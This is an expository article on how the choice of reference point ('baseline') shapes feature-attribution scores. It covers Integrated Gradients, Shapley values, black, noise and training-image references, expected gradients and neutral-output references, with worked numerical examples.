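# The reference point in feature attribution: neutral inputs, background data and pairing rules

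## What a reference point does in feature attribution

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a model and one input and gives each feature of that input a score, called its attribution, for how much the feature contributed to the output. Features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries in a loan application. A positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that the feature lowered it. Developers use the scores to find faults in models, and a doctor can use them to see which part of a retinal photograph led a network to its diagnosis.

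Most methods compute the scores by comparing the input with a second point. The input whose prediction needs explaining is the *explained input* ("explicand" in some papers). The second point is the *reference point*, or reference, which much of the literature calls a "baseline". A reference can be a black image, the average of a dataset, or the record of a real person whose loan application succeeded. Researchers disagree about which kind is best. Some look for a neutral reference, one that carries no information or yields a prediction that favors no outcome, and others compare the input with real observations. The choice matters because changing the reference can change how the features rank or turn a positive score negative, even when the model and the input stay the same.

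### Why attribution needs a second point

If a pixel contributed to a prediction, the prediction would have been different without it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that attribution needs a reference because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with an outcome in which the cause was absent. A neural network gives no direct way to make a feature absent. An image classifier built for 10,000 pixel values needs all 10,000, and even a pixel that is "off" has a value. The reference supplies the value used to represent absence. The method then divides the difference in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, among the features, rather than the output $f(x)$ itself, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the explained input and $x'$ the reference.

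Models simple enough to read by eye also need a reference point. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, which multiplies every feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Relative to a reference $x'$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so each reference gives a different set of scores. The obvious answer, $w_i x_i$, is right only when the reference is all zeros.

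An all-zero reference can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. If the dataset codes male as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0 against the all-zero reference. If it codes male as 1, his gender receives −10 from an equivalent model. Both attributions are calculated correctly, but they differ because the reference is male under the first coding and female under the second. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list as a desirable property of an attribution method that changing a feature's units should not change the scores, provided that the reference is converted too. For example, a reference of 0 degrees Celsius has to become 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

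### Two formulas

The natural starting point is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the model's output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. Computing it requires no explicit reference, but it measures sensitivity at only one point, and that sensitivity can fall to zero where a feature has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is higher by 1 than at $x = 0$.

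Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the explained input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the feature's values in the explained input and in the reference. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along a straight line from the reference to the explained input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value. In the single-input example, with 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature's value changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in output.

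The second formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out a joint payoff among players. Features take the place of players. A feature that has joined the game has its value from the explained input, and a feature that has not joined has its value from the reference. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call the resulting mixture a *composite input*. Let $z(S)$ stand for the composite input that takes the features in a set $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $x'$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

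$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\Big[f\big(z(S \cup \{i\})\big) - f\big(z(S)\big)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial. The bracket holds the marginal contribution of feature $i$: the change in output when $i$ switches from its reference value to its actual value, after the features in $S$ have already switched. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features can switch. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ composite inputs, which generally puts exact calculation out of reach beyond about 20 features. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and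 Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used family of methods for approximating these values.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when they use the same reference. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with (1, 3) as the explained input and (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while the Shapley value attributes 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

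A composite of two plausible inputs can be implausible, such as a house with six bedrooms and the floor area of a studio flat, and a model's output on an input unlike its training data may mean little. Points on the straight line used by Integrated Gradients can be just as unrealistic. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that a line between two physically possible weather states may pass through states with no physical meaning. So choosing a real observation as the reference does not by itself ensure that the model is evaluated only on inputs like its training data.

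### Completeness holds for every reference

Both formulas satisfy *completeness* (game theorists say "efficiency"): the attributions add up to the output at the explained input minus the output at the reference,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

To prove this for Integrated Gradients, let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's output at the point $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, the rate of change of $g$ is the sum over all features of the gradient with respect to feature $i$ times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it also gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$.

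The Shapley value averages each feature's marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can be switched, one at a time, from their reference values to their values in the explained input. In any one order, the first composite input is the reference and the last is the explained input. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the marginal contributions add up to the whole change in output. This total is the same for every order, so the averaged contributions also add up to it.

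Neither proof relies on any fact about $x'$, so completeness holds whether the reference is a black image, a gray image, a photograph of a dog or random noise. Showing that the attributions sum correctly is therefore no evidence that the reference is a good one. Sundararajan and Najmi regard completeness as part of the framing of the problem, since it fixes the quantity to divide once someone has picked $x'$. It doesn't determine how to divide that quantity. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that there are infinitely many ways to split one number among several features.

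The property is still useful for checking the calculation. Computers approximate the integral with a sum over small steps along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They advise developers to add steps when the total is too far off.

### Two pixels, three references

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness $a$ and $b$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a model computes $f = 3a + 2b$. The input to explain is (0.6, 0.8), for which the model outputs 3.4. The gradients are 3 and 2 everywhere, so the integral for each pixel is just its weight $w_i$, and the pixel's attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also uses this shortcut for linear models.

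| Reference | Output at reference | Difference to divide | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 3.4 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Gray (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| White (1, 1) | 5 | −1.6 | 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 | 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 |

The Shapley value gives the same numbers. The gray reference produces four composite inputs, with outputs of 2.5 (both pixels gray), 2.8 (only $a$ switched), 3.1 (only $b$ switched) and 3.4 (both switched). Switching $a$ adds 0.3 and switching $b$ adds 0.6, in either order.

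Pixel $a$ contributes slightly more than pixel $b$ against black, but only half as much against gray. Both scores are negative against white, because both pixels are darker than white and the model's output falls with darkness. All three rows satisfy completeness. The statement "pixel $a$ contributed 1.8" therefore has no definite meaning unless it includes the reference point, which here is black.

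Mamalakis and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network. They trained it on climate simulations to estimate the global mean temperature, with the natural variability of single simulations averaged out, from one simulation's temperature map for the year. Then they explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022, against four references:

- With a map of zeros, for which the output was close to 0°C, the attributions summed to 15.4 and lay mostly between 55°S and 55°N.
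- With the average map of 1850–1880 (14.1°C), they summed to 1.3. The Himalayas and eastern Asia now stood out, and much of the deep tropics dropped away.
- With the simulated map of 2025 (15.7°C), they summed to −0.3.
- With the average map of 2070–2100 (18°C), they summed to −2.6, and most of the globe had negative scores.

The team ran both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and the two methods produced almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference. In this network, the choice of reference affected the maps far more than the choice of method. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement to a simple network and a nearly linear task, so it may not extend to larger models. Their advice to compare attribution methods only on the same reference still applies to those models, because a difference between references can be mistaken for a difference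 between methods.

Some attribution methods imply a reference that the user never chose. Input×Gradient, a common shortcut, multiplies each feature by its gradient, which amounts to comparing the input with an all-zero one. Higgs and colleagues applied it to a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation model of chaos. In raw coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state. If the researcher first rescales the inputs to have a mean of zero, the implicit reference becomes the average state, so this routine data preparation changes what the scores mean. In their experiment, the signed scores from plain gradients were close to uncorrelated with those from such implicit-reference methods (−0.08 to 0.02).

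Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions should depend on the reference, and that this is a fault only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their scores as the only possible ones. Their checklist for attribution studies therefore includes stating the reference. They are right about how to read a score, but their argument does not help anyone choose a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues believed that most deep networks have a natural reference at which the prediction is neutral. Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral reference may not exist, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes one as rare in tabular data, where changing the reference from zero to the mean or median can fundamentally shift the attributions.

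### One reference or many

A researcher can also use a set of real observations, called *background data*, as references. The method computes attributions against each observation and averages the results. Completeness still holds, with the average output on the background data replacing $f(x')$. Merrick and Taly showed that Shapley values computed against a distribution of references are averages of single-reference Shapley values, although this result does not cover versions of SHAP that fill in values consistent with the features already present.

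Averaging scores over several references can give a different result from using the average of those references as a single reference. The two methods agree for the two-pixel model because it is linear, so the mean of its black and white rows is 0.3 and 0.6, the same as the gray row. They differ for the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), which Sarpong and Commey use as their running example. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, since only the second has changed. With (0, 1), the scores swap. Their average is 1/2 for each feature, with a sum of 1. The midpoint of the two references is (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.25. With that single reference, each feature receives 0.375, with a sum of 0.75. An average reference may also contain a value that never occurs in the dataset, such as the mean of a gender column, half male and half female,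 which Chen and colleagues mention.

Averages can also hide disagreement. The score of 0.3 for pixel $a$ is the midpoint between 1.8 and −1.2, which have opposite signs. A researcher can inspect the single-reference attributions before averaging them, and Merrick and Taly use such attributions to put confidence intervals on the average.

### Reference, replacement value and pairing policy

In tests of attributions, "baseline" can also mean a *replacement value*, which is used after the scores have been calculated from a reference. In a deletion test, a researcher overwrites the highest-ranked features with replacement values and watches the output. In the two-pixel example, the black reference ranks $a$ above $b$. Overwriting with black supports that ranking, since the output falls by 1.8 for $a$ and 1.6 for $b$, but overwriting with gray contradicts it, since the output falls by 0.3 for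 $a$ and 0.6 for $b$.

A *pairing policy* is the rule for choosing which reference to compare with each explained input. Comparing every photograph with the same black image is one such policy. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes three others, each of which uses a single real case from the background data as the reference. The first uses a random case. The second uses a case close to the explained input on a general measure of distance, which requires no knowledge of the field. The third uses a case that is comparable by the field's own criteria, much as a property valuer looks for recent sales of properties similar in location, size and condition.

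Two analysts with the same model, formula and background data can thus report different attributions for the same house if they pair it with different neighbours. The pairing policy also determines which features can receive credit. Both formulas give zero to a feature whose value is the same in the explained input and the reference, so an analyst who pairs each house with one at exactly the same location will always find that location contributed nothing to the predicted price.

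## Black, gray, blurred and noise images as references for image classifiers

An image classifier gives a score to each category in a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale", and attribution divides one of these scores among the pixels. The usual reference is an all-black image. Sundararajan and colleagues used one when they introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017, and Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, still describe it as standard practice. A well-known fault of this reference is that black pixels receive no credit, even when they make up the object. Researchers have also tried gray, blurred and random images, as well as ordinary photographs. Each choice makes a different assumption about what missing information looks like.

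### The argument for black

Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a reference, the first being that the model's score for it should be near zero. Attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so when $f(x')$ is close to zero, they add up to roughly $f(x)$, and a reader can treat them as shares of the score without thinking about the reference. Black images meet this condition in the image models the paper discusses.

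A near-zero score is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant". If the altered photograph is then used as the reference for a photograph of an elephant, traces of the microscope can appear in the attributions. The second condition is therefore "a complete absence of signal", so that whatever appears in the attributions belongs to the explained image. A black image contains no objects, but neither does an image of random noise, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. They added that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which concerns the appearance of the attributions rather than their accuracy.

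Forgetting the reference can change how an attribution map is read, as an example in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows. The paper explains a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions gathered on a few pixels that looked like lesions, with negative scores inside each lesion and positive ones around its edge, and the paper concludes that the network focuses on the edge. But the reference is a black image, and no pixel is darker than black, so the difference $x_i - x'_i$ between a pixel and its reference value is never negative. A negative score therefore means that brightness lowered the output. The same map would fit a network that responds to dark centers as well as to edges.

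*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) keeps black as the default reference but rejects the first condition. Cui and Fan worked with DETR, a network that finds objects in an image and outputs a class score and four box coordinates for each one. These outputs are nonzero even for a black image. They argue that the problem is harder to see in classifiers because a final step called softmax turns raw scores into probabilities and pushes the weaker categories toward zero. Box coordinates do not pass through softmax. Finding an image for which every output is zero would mean running the network backward, which they consider almost impossible. They recommend choosing the reference based on the input alone, accepting whatever the model outputs for it, and presenting the attributions as an explanation of the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the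 reference.

That advice agrees with completeness and works for any image, as they say. Their case for black in particular is weaker. They argue that people and models both understand pictures through pixel values, which implicitly start from zero, much as people measure a car's speed from the stationary road. But many networks do not receive a zero for a black pixel. The classifiers tested in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) first subtract an average color from every pixel, so a zero inside those networks stands for gray.

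Cui and Fan's experiments also don't show that black is better than other references, because every run of their method used a black one. They measured attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. On 1,194 images of everyday scenes, their version of Integrated Gradients, applied to features late in DETR, had an error of 0.03 for class probabilities, compared with 0.98 for ODAM, an earlier method that multiplies features by their gradients. Completeness holds for all references, so a small error shows only that the numerical approximation of the integral was accurate. Cui and Fan do object to the noise images in the 2017 paper, but their reason is that a near-zero score doesn't justify leaving the reference out of the explanation.

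### Why black pixels receive no credit

With a black reference, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in Integrated Gradients is zero for every black pixel, so the pixel's attribution is zero however large its gradient is.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, *Distill*, 2020) demonstrates the effect with Inception V4, a network that correctly classifies more than 80% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a large benchmark collection of labeled photographs. With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale received no credit. Readers of the online article can select other colors as the reference, and areas of the selected color then disappear from the map. The article calls this blindness to the reference color. Kavak and Wachinger found it in a photograph of a dark ski mask.

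A two-pixel model, $f = b(1 - a)$, shows the problem exactly. Here $a$ and $b$ are brightness values from 0 to 1, and the output is high when $a$ is dark and $b$ is bright. The explained input is (0, 1), with an output of 1. Both pixels matter equally, since switching either one to its opposite extreme reduces the output to 0.

- Against black, (0, 0), pixel $a$ receives 0 and pixel $b$ receives 1.
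- Against white, (1, 1), pixel $a$ receives 1 and pixel $b$ receives 0.
- Against gray, (0.5, 0.5), each pixel receives 0.375. They sum to 0.75, because the output for gray is 0.25.

A black reference uses the same value for a missing pixel and a pixel that really is black. Its defenders can reply that a reference represents absence, so a feature absent from the explained input should receive no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues accept that this is central to the idea of a reference, but they illustrate the problem with a medical example. A model estimates a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar, and has correctly learned that very low levels are dangerous. If a patient's level is 0, which would be fatal, an all-zero reference gives blood sugar an attribution of 0, although it is the reason for the high risk.

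Bright pixels can receive too much credit when the reference is zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that these scores mix how much a pixel affects the model's output with how far its value is from zero. A pale sky can therefore receive credit even when its gradients are fairly small.

Another difficulty is that the line from black to the photograph begins with very dim copies of the picture. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the network's output for the correct class along this line and found that it rose early and then flattened, with the large gradients near the black end. Much of the attribution therefore comes from images far darker than ordinary photographs, and the network's behavior on them may be a poor guide to how it handles the photograph itself.

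### Other images that could represent missing information

The simplest replacement for black is another constant color, usually the average color of the training images, which for ImageNet is a uniform gray. This assumes that the average is the best guess for an unknown pixel. No pixel is much more than half the brightness range away from mid-gray, so bright areas lose the advantage that a black reference gives them. But gray areas receive no attribution, so the result for a photograph of an elephant may be as poor as it was for the killer whale with a black reference. Sturmfels and colleagues conclude that any constant color gives no attribution to areas that match it.

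Sturmfels and colleagues then try to remove the fault with the *maximum distance* reference, the valid image that differs most from the explained one. It replaces each dark value with the brightest possible value and each bright value with the darkest. Every value changes by at least half the brightness range, so no pixel loses its attribution by matching the reference. But the result is a harsh negative of the original picture, in which the outline of the object can remain visible. They reject it as a picture of missing information because it contains so much information about the explained input. It also gives mid-gray pixels only half the weight of black and white ones.

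Blurring the explained input removes detail but keeps the overall colors. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who had proposed blurring as a natural way to delete part of a picture, and it matches the everyday sense of being unable to make something out. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbors, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ measures how much a pixel differs from its surroundings, and edges and fine texture score highly. The middle of an evenly colored area scores close to zero whatever its color, so the flank of the killer whale may disappear again. Sarpong and Commey depict the blurred image as a reference for which every point on the line to the input resembles the training data, but a line between two realistic images can still pass through unrealistic ones.

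*Uniform noise* assigns each pixel a random color, with all values equally likely. It represents knowing nothing about a missing pixel, not even that it probably resembles its neighbors. Unlike a blurred image, it does not favor edges. A single noise image still matches the explained input in places by chance. For a brightness value near the middle of the range, about one random draw in ten differs from it by less than 5% of the range. Those pixels receive little credit, so the attribution map contains speckles that come from the reference.

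The *Gaussian noise* reference in the *Distill* article adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel of the explained input. A setting $\sigma$ controls the width of the curve. With a small $\sigma$, the reference is a grainy copy of the picture that still holds most of its information. The pixel values must stay within the valid range, so the reference approaches uniform noise as $\sigma$ grows. Kavak and Wachinger instead use "Gaussian" for noise that is centered on mid-gray and does not depend on the explained input.

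The remaining option is to use training photographs. A missing pixel can then take any value it has in real images, and neighboring pixels keep their usual relation to each other. Sturmfels and colleagues justify this with the usual assumption in supervised learning that training and test images come from the same distribution. Photographs fail the second condition from 2017, since a picture of a dog is full of signal. Used as the only reference, that picture could leave the dog's outline in the map, so photographs make sense only in large numbers.

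### Expected gradients

Averaging over many references removes most of the marks that any one of them leaves. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the references come, such as uniform noise or the training set. The average attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$ is the attribution against one reference. The integral in Integrated Gradients is itself an average, over positions $\alpha$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Gabriel Erion and colleagues combined the two averages in a method called *expected gradients*:

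$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{EG}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Expected gradients draws its references from the training data. To estimate the attribution for feature $i$, a computer randomly picks a reference $x'$ and a point on the straight line between $x'$ and the input $x$, multiplies the gradient at that point by $x_i - x'_i$, and averages the results over many draws.

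A black pixel now gets zero attribution only from references that are black in the same place, and it can get nonzero attribution from the others. In the two-pixel model above, averaging over the black and white references gives 1/2 to each pixel, which matches their equal roles.

Averaging over several references only partly solves the problem of pixels that match the reference receiving no attribution, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In a linear model, the average attribution is the weight times the difference between the pixel and the mean of the references, so a pixel at that mean still receives zero. Averaging helps when the model responds distinctively to the pixel's color. For example, suppose a one-pixel model outputs 1 for mid-gray and its output falls linearly to 0 at black and at white. A mid-gray pixel receives 0 against a mid-gray reference, but 1/2 against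 uniform noise, because the model's average output on the noise is 1/2.

Expected gradients needs more computing time than Integrated Gradients. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for each method and checked how closely the attributions summed to the correct total. Integrated Gradients appeared to have converged, while expected gradients converged more slowly. Integrated Gradients spaces its 500 points evenly along one line, whereas expected gradients samples single points at random on lines from many references. With random sampling, halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. Sturmfels and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide whether removing the color blindness is worth the extra computing time.

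Deng and colleagues favor averaging because it lowers the chance that one reference dominates the result. Anh (2025) objects that expected gradients gives poor references the same weight as good ones, and proposes weighting each reference by its fitness for the explained input. Measuring fitness still requires deciding what makes a reference good. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids sampling from a dataset by taking its references from points along the line between a starting image and the explained input. If the starting image is black, though, any black pixel in the explained input stays black at every point on that line, so it still receives no attribution.

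### The link to SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to an image many times, computes an attribution map each time and averages the maps. It has no explicit reference, but it turns out to be closely related to expected gradients. Suppose that the references are noisy copies of the explained input, $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Then $x - x' = -\varepsilon$, the point at position $\alpha$ on the line is $x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon$, and expected gradients becomes

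$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the image computes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the whole noisy image, not just by the noise as expected gradients does. It also takes every gradient at the noisy image, while expected gradients samples points along the line between the original and noisy images. SmoothGrad's scores therefore do not generally add up to a difference in output.

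Sturmfels and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this link may explain why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, so a network's output can depend on one pixel in a group and not the rest. Adding independent noise to each pixel makes their colors less similar, which may spread the credit more evenly across the group.

A smoother map, or one that outlines the object more clearly, is not necessarily more accurate. To show this, Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after changing the top left corner of every image so that the corner's brightness encoded the digit. The network was more than 99% accurate. An edge detector, which does not use the network, traced the digits neatly, while expected gradients with training images highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed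 that the network relied heavily on it. In their deletion tests on ImageNet, training images and uniform noise both did well as references, and the researchers did not conclude which reference is best.

### Noise references against generative flows

Several recent methods change the line as well as the reference. They use a generative model of the kind that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. Run backward from a photograph, such a model yields a noise image that belongs to that photograph, and the intermediate pictures form a curved path between the two. The hope is that these pictures look more natural to the classifier than dimmed photographs do. Kavak and Wachinger object that this changes two things at once, so an improvement over black could come from either. They write every path as a straight line plus a deviation:

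$$\gamma(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)x' + \alpha x + \xi_\alpha,$$

where $\xi_\alpha$ is zero at both ends. By completeness, changing the reference $x'$ changes the total to divide, while bending the path only moves credit between features. For the model $f = x_1 x_2$, with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the explained input, a straight line gives each feature 1/2. A path that raises $x_1$ first and $x_2$ afterward gives them 0 and 1.

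Kavak and Wachinger also found a weakness in the theory behind one of these methods. Cenwei Zhang and colleagues had proposed following paths of optimal transport, which move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. When the cost is squared distance, these paths are straight lines, so in the exact case the method reduces to ordinary Integrated Gradients with a particular reference for each image.

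Kavak and Wachinger used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of cats and dogs, and about 1,000 of flowers. They explained two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2, and derived paths from two generative models, PixelDiT and an older diffusion model from OpenAI. Nine measures of attribution quality over these datasets and classifiers gave 48 statistical comparisons per generative model. They then removed components of the generative method step by step.

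1. *Straightening the path.* They kept each photograph's own noise image but replaced the curved path with a straight line. With the diffusion model, the straight line was better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With PixelDiT the result was mixed, 10 better and 13 worse.
2. *Shuffling the references.* They then gave each photograph a noise image that belonged to another photograph. Across both models, this was better in 33 of 96 comparisons and worse in 7.
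3. *Removing the generative model.* Finally they drew fresh Gaussian noise for each photograph. Compared with the full generative method, this was better in 40 comparisons and worse in none for the diffusion model, and better in 23 and worse in 5 for PixelDiT.

The shuffling step tests whether it helps to pair each input with its own matched reference. A noise image matched to the explained input brought no consistent benefit over one matched to a different input, so the exact match appears to matter little for noise. Matching may still help when the references are real observations, which can differ from the explained input in meaningful ways.

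Kavak and Wachinger recommend averaging Integrated Gradients over several noise images, a method they call *Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients*. In their setup, pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). They draw each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then set any value outside the range to the nearest limit. About a sixth of the values therefore become exactly −1 and another sixth exactly 1. They use 16 such images, with 100 steps each. This needs about 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single reference, but no generative model or dataset.

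The following averages cover both classifiers and all datasets that allow the measure. Deletion and insertion scores track the probability of the correct class as the test removes or restores pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. The pointing game records how often the top pixel lies on the object. Class similarity compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class, and a high value means the map hardly depends on the class.

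| Reference and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Training photographs, expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| PixelDiT noise, curved path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| One Gaussian noise image, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
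| 16 Gaussian noise images, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

The version that averaged over 16 noise images ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. Kavak and Wachinger also averaged 16 randomized paths from one fixed noise image, to test whether extra computation was more useful for varying the reference or the path. Averaging over noise images did better in 40 of the 48 comparisons and worse in one.

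These results are strong evidence against black as a default for such classifiers. The deletion and insertion tests may exaggerate how poorly black does, because they replace pixels with the dataset's average color, which is far from black but near the center of both noise and training photographs. But black also does worse on the pointing game and class similarity, which do not replace pixels. Even Input×Gradient, whose implicit all-zero reference is mid-gray on this scale, beat Integrated Gradients with black on all five measures that replace pixels.

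The evidence comparing noise with real images is much weaker. A single noise image beat the training photographs on six of the nine measures, but lost on insertion, class similarity and one other. Using 16 noise images beat the photographs on all nine, but the two methods differed in more than their references. The noise method took 100 steps along a separate line for each noise image, while expected gradients took one random point for each photograph, and Kavak and Wachinger don't report how many samples it used. A difference in computation alone could explain part of the gap, since using 16 noise images instead of one lowered the deletion score from 0.127 to 0.090 without changing the type of reference.

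The choice of measure can also affect the answer. *BEE Metric-Adapted Explanations via Baseline Exploration-Exploitation* notes that different measures favor different maps, and adapts the distribution of references to the measure the user selects. A good score on that measure is then weak evidence that the references represent missing information well. Kavak and Wachinger make a similar complaint about a diffusion method whose developers trained its guidance on the quantity they later used to test it. When the developers switched the guidance off, the method kept 96–99% of its best score.

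A fair test of noise against real images would average over 16 training photographs, each with its own straight line of 100 steps, and compare the result with that from the 16 noise images. Kavak and Wachinger did not include this test, and Cui and Fan used only a black image, so the choice between noise and real images remains open.

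## References chosen because the model's output is neutral

A model can respond strongly to black, gray and noise images, even though they look empty to people. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones, where an all-black image is highly informative. Tan therefore looks for references that leave the model undecided, regardless of how they look to people or how typical they are of the data. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's prediction and an undecided one.

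### Four meanings of a neutral output

Researchers disagree about which output counts as neutral. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 30% probability of default. The average probability across all applicants is 5%, and the bank rejects anyone above 20%.

| Definition of neutral | Output at reference | Difference to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Score near zero | 0% | +30 points |
| Average prediction | 5% | +25 points |
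| Decision threshold | 20% | +10 points |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 50% | −20 points |

Sundararajan and colleagues set the condition in 2017 that the reference should have a near-zero score. This condition fits this example badly, because a default probability of zero is a confident prediction that the applicant will repay. Tan found a similar problem in a network that classifies handwritten digits. An optimizer lowered the score for a digit in 1,000 small steps and reached many images that scored below the usual "uninformative" ones. The score can keep falling after all evidence for a digit has gone, because changes to the image can still add evidence against it.

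*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines the neutral output as the decision threshold, the value at which the decision-maker's choice changes. Tan prefers equal probabilities, where the model's uncertainty is greatest. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) uses the average prediction because it is the best guess without any information about the case. When only 5% of applicants default, a prediction of 50% is a serious warning, so Hentschel's definition describes ignorance better than Tan's. But a rejected applicant probably wants to know what pushed the prediction over the 20% threshold, and explaining that requires using the threshold as the neutral output.

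### Many inputs share one neutral output

Choosing a neutral output does not determine the attributions, because different inputs can produce the same output. Take the two-pixel model $f = 3a + 2b$ again, with (0.6, 0.8) as the explained input and 2.5 as the neutral output. The gray image (0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, and so does (5/6, 0), which has one bright pixel and one black pixel. The attributions of $a$ and $b$ are 0.3 and 0.6 against gray, and −0.7 and 1.6 against (5/6, 0). Both pairs add up to 0.9, as completeness requires, but the attribution of $a$ is positive in the first and negative in the second. Over all valid images with an output of 2.5, it ranges from −0.7 to 1.3.

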